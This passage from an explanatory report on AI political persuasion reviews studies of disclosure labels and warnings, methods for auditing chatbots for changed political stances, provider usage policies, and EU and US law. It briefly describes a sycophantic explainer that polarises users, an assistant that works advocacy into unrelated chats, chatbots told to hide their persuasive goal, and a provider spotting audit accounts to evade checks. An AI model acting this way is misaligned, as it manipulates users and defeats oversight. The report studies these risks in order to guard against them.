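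The follow-up is less sensitive. In the first UK study by Hackenburg and colleagues, roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month. At that rate, a 2-point shift would shrink to about 0.8 points, and detecting it would take about 5,500 people per group. A follow-up of affordable size can therefore detect a large, lasting shift but can't rule out a small one.

### Shifts that cancel out

An average can hide a good deal of persuasion. Suppose the explainer is sycophantic and gives everyone better arguments for what they already believe.

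| Starting view of the charge | Share of participants | Shift in support (points) |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 50% | +6 |
| Against | 50% | −6 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0 |

The explainer passes the 2-point test even though it moves the two camps 12 points further apart. Shifts can also cancel out across issues, if a model favours the left's answer on transport and the right's on housing.

The council should therefore calculate the shift in three directions: towards the policy, towards each person's starting view, and towards the left or right. It should also report supporters and opponents separately, and compare each camp with people in the control group who started with similar views. Extreme first answers tend to become milder when people are asked again, and without this comparison that change could look like an effect of the chatbot. A precise estimate for each camp requires as many people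 in each as the full sample, which doubles the cost.

Shifts can also cancel out between people who differ in ways nobody thought to measure. Comparing the spread of final opinions in each group offers only a little protection. If half the participants moved up 6 points and half moved down 6, regardless of where they started, a standard deviation of 25 would rise only to 25.7.

### Telling people what they are talking to

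Labeling a message as AI-written seems to barely change how persuasive it is. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about its author. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed that increase by 0.1 points, with a margin of error of just under 2 points either way.

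Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found the same in live conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked with GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for a policy on behalf of an unnamed campaign. The model used the most effective prompt from Hackenburg's experiments, and only the disclosure on the survey page differed between participants.

| What participants saw | Rise in support (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
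| An "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked with an AI, even those who saw no label. Participants who saw the chatbot's instructions learned which position it would argue for, how it would try to persuade them, and that it had been told to hide its goal. Because they saw all of this on one card, the experiment can't show which part protected them.

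A much vaguer warning may also work. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people in a few sentences that someone can prompt a language model to persuade, and that the model may present information selectively. They tested the warning on 1,992 Americans who discussed housing with GPT-4.1 and 1,216 who discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. It cut opinion change by 48% (uncertainty range 37% to 60%), without a detectable fall in general trust in AI.

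In the Grok experiment, one group also learned which side the model would argue. Their opinions moved 3.5 points less than those of people who got no warning, compared with 3.2 points less for people who got only the general warning. Perhaps hinting at a motive matters more than giving the details. But with about 400 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate extra benefit.

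The estimate that the warning cuts opinion change by half is also uncertain. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the same results in points instead of percentages, the warning reduced opinion change by 2.1 points, while the average change without a warning was 8.4 points. That would be a reduction of only a quarter. The warning clearly helps, but the size of its effect is unsettled because the calculations weight the topics differently and the 8.4 average is itself very uncertain (0.5 to 16.3).

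### Warnings also block good information

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested warnings in a setting where persuasion was arguably desirable. They recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on an issue, such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then argued for the economists' view over three rounds.

Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, which cut persuasion by 23%. A stronger warning added political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. It cut persuasion by 28%. The share of people who completely abandoned their original view fell from 34% to 22%. After the stronger warning, people also wrote more and argued back more.

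A neutral notice that AI systems may show bias despite efforts to correct it had no detectable effect, although Orchinik and Rand's similar general warning did work. Their warning may have worked because it mentioned a motive, while the neutral notice described a flaw that companies try to fix. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments were separate and covered different topics.

A warning makes people resist the speaker, whether or not the speaker is right. An opponent of the car charge could discredit an honest explanation of it by warning Conservatives that a left-wing company built the model.

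Teaching people how models work might make them more selective about what persuades them. In Fan, Ge and colleagues' *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model in training by predicting words, copying example answers and choosing replies that would earn a reward. Their odds of being persuaded afterwards were 42% lower than those of people who had watched a video on the history of AI. However, the study had only 274 participants, and the uncertainty range for the reduction runs from almost zero to about two-thirds. It also tested persuasion only on donating money and choosing a hotel.

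Another weakness of disclosure is that the persuader has to provide it. People who saw the instructions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment thought worse of the campaign's methods and favoured stronger penalties against it. Only honest campaigns would face this reaction, so the researchers argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. The effect may also fade as people get used to such notices.

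### How an outside audit could detect a changed stance

Auditors usually can't see a chatbot's prompt or weights, but anyone can record its answers. Badouard reports in *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter* (2026) that regulators in France and elsewhere in Europe are bringing in data specialists to develop new audit methods. France's next presidential election is due in April 2027.

A basic audit would ask a chatbot the same political questions every month from ordinary accounts, in neutral wording and in wording that favours each side. It should also include scripted arguments, since a model's political lean may appear only when a user argues with it. Graders who don't know when an answer was given would rate its political position and record which facts and sources it used.

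Answers vary by chance, so the audit needs many of them. If 50% of answers favour the car charge one month and 60% do the next, auditors need about 390 answers from each month for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Asking four questions a hundred times each would produce enough answers, but auditors would learn little about how the model responds to other questions. It is better to ask many different questions a few times each.

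Auditors also need to check whether the chatbot's answers on other subjects, and other companies' chatbots, changed too. A new model version may alter answers on every subject, and a news event may alter the answers of every company's chatbot. A change confined to one company and one subject is more suspicious, but proving that anyone intended it would take access to the prompt, the training records or the people responsible.

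Direct questions would miss an assistant like the one built by Velez and colleagues, which worked its argument into conversations about other things. Auditors would have to send it ordinary requests, such as help with a budget. If it brought up basic income in 3.4% of conversations, as that assistant did, 87 conversations would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention. An assistant could mention basic income once without trying to persuade anyone, so auditors would need many more conversations to show that the rate had risen. A company could also recognise the test accounts and treat them differently. Using conversations that real users volunteer would help, but those users would give up some privacy.

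### Company rules

Model providers publish usage policies that customers must accept. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 ban political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and attempts to discourage people from voting. Anthropic had a similarly broad ban until September 2025, when a narrower one took effect to allow policy research, civic education and political writing. The narrower ban covers uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Google's policy of December 2024 forbids misleading claims about democratic processes when they are meant to deceive. Meta's terms for its open Llama 3 models forbid disinformation and presenting the model's output as human, but contain no general ban on campaigning. Companies revise these policies often, so a campaign has to check the version in force.

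Under those versions, an advocate for the car charge would break OpenAI's rules if it ran as part of a campaign. It might comply with Anthropic's if it were open about its purpose and didn't target particular voters. None of the four would stop a council from running an explainer or a mediator.

A policy also doesn't guarantee how a model will behave. In the persuasion experiments, commercial models from several of these companies argued for whichever side the researchers assigned. A provider can suspend a customer who breaks the rules, but it has to notice the violation first, and a campaign's messages can look much like anyone else's.

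Open models are even harder to control. Once a campaign has downloaded one, the provider can't see its conversations or cut off its access. Hackenburg's team made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so a campaign that a commercial provider turns away can use an open model instead. Providers retain some control for now, because the small model relied on a scorer trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI could refuse to train others like it. Refusing would no longer help once someone built an adequate scorer from an open model.

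Usage policies can matter legally even if they stop few campaigns. According to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, draft EU guidance would place multi-purpose systems under stricter rules unless their providers consistently exclude high-risk uses in contracts, marketing and technical documents. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a customer who puts a general system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. A provider's ban on campaigning can therefore shift responsibility to a campaign that breaks it.

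### European law

Three parts of the EU's AI Act bear on political dialogue models, and they apply from different dates.

The EU ban on harmful manipulation and deception has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. It covers techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A model that argued for one side with selective but true arguments would rarely meet that description. It is also unclear whether a changed vote counts as significant harm.

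Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are talking with an AI, unless it is obvious. This kind of notice made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The Act has no equivalent duty to reveal which side a chatbot is arguing or what its instructions are, although that disclosure halved the chatbot's effect.

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest relevant rules for AI systems meant to sway an election, a referendum or people's votes, if people are directly exposed to the output. It classes these systems as high-risk, and providers must assess and manage their risks before putting them on the market. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes how an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. The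 European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Until then, a campaign can use such a system in the EU without these rules being met.

The examples on the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page classify a chatbot as high-risk if political actors use it to persuade voters to support a candidate or policy. Voting-advice applications that match people with parties are also high-risk. Neutral chatbots that tell voters where and when to vote are not high-risk, and neither are tools that only draft slogans for campaign staff to review, even though voters may eventually see those slogans.

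*Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis by the European democracy organisation EPD, examines the Commission's draft guidelines in more detail. The guidelines classify a system by its purpose, regardless of who runs it or whether it succeeds in influencing anyone. A general chatbot stays outside the high-risk category if it refuses to give voting advice or provides only neutral facts about elections. One without such safeguards could count as a voting-advice tool. EPD welcomes this but complains that the draft doesn't state it prominently or say which safeguards are enough. The Commission expects to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

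A test based on a system's purpose suits an open advocate but is weak against the cases users would find hardest to notice. A council that secretly instructed its explainer to favour the charge would be breaking the rules, but its public documents would describe a neutral service. An explainer that was biased by accident would probably fall outside the category, however much it changed people's opinions. The pre-release experiment would catch both cases because it measures the effect on opinion.

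The EU also has a regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025. Political adverts must carry a label, name their sponsor and, if the sponsor uses personal data to choose who sees them, include an explanation of how. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr read the regulation as not covering chatbots, but they suggest borrowing its approach so that users learn what a chatbot is meant to do. The regulation defines political advertising broadly, so a regulator could disagree with their reading when a chatbot argues for a campaign. An advert inviting people to talk with such a chatbot would need a label in any case.

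### American law

US state laws mostly target deception about whether a speaker is human or a recording is real. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence their vote. A clear statement that the speaker is a bot is enough to comply, so an advocate could obey the law with a notice that does little to protect anyone. Since January 2026, Texas has required government agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, which would cover a city's explainer or mediator.

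More than two dozen states also have laws on deceptive AI-made media in elections. These laws mainly target fake images, recordings and videos of candidates, so they usually don't apply to ordinary text conversations. Stricter laws could face a constitutional challenge. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one for violating freedom of speech.

Federal rules on political neutrality apply to what the government buys. President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a December 2025 Reuters report that vendors would have to measure political bias in the models they sell to the government.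 A vendor could offer even-handedness scores as evidence, but those measure a model's replies, not their effect on readers. The order doesn't bind a city council or a campaign, though companies may prefer to train one model that satisfies every customer.

### Which rules cover which role

The table assumes that residents will vote on the car charge in a referendum.

| Rule | Advocate | Balanced explainer | Mediator |
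|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | Only in extreme cases | Only in extreme cases | Only in extreme cases |
| EU duty to reveal that it is an AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Yes | No, unless it gives voting advice | Probably not |
| EU political advertising rules | Its adverts, and perhaps the chatbot | Probably not | Probably not |
| California's bot law | If it poses as a person to deceive voters | Rarely | Rarely |
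| US federal neutrality rules | If a federal agency buys the model | If a federal agency buys the model | If a federal agency buys the model |

The advocate's status under the Act would be less clear if the council itself were going to decide on the charge. The Commission's example mentions persuading voters to support a policy, but the Act's wording covers only elections, referendums and voting.

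An explainer that sets out the arguments for and against the charge falls between the Commission's examples, because it does more than give polling times but doesn't match anyone with a side. If a resident says she cares most about clean air and asks how to vote, an answer of "yes" would bring the explainer close to a voting-advice application. The council could avoid this by having it explain how the charge would affect air quality and decline to recommend a vote.

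None of the Commission's examples is a civic mediator. The Act has a separate high-risk category that includes alternative dispute resolution, but it covers systems that help apply the law to the facts of a case, and two neighbours discussing a traffic policy are not in a legal dispute. A mediator used only to find wording both neighbours can accept is not meant to influence a vote, even if their opinions shift. If the council used it in the weeks before the referendum to build support for the version of the charge on the ballot, it would be much harder to distinguish from an advocate.
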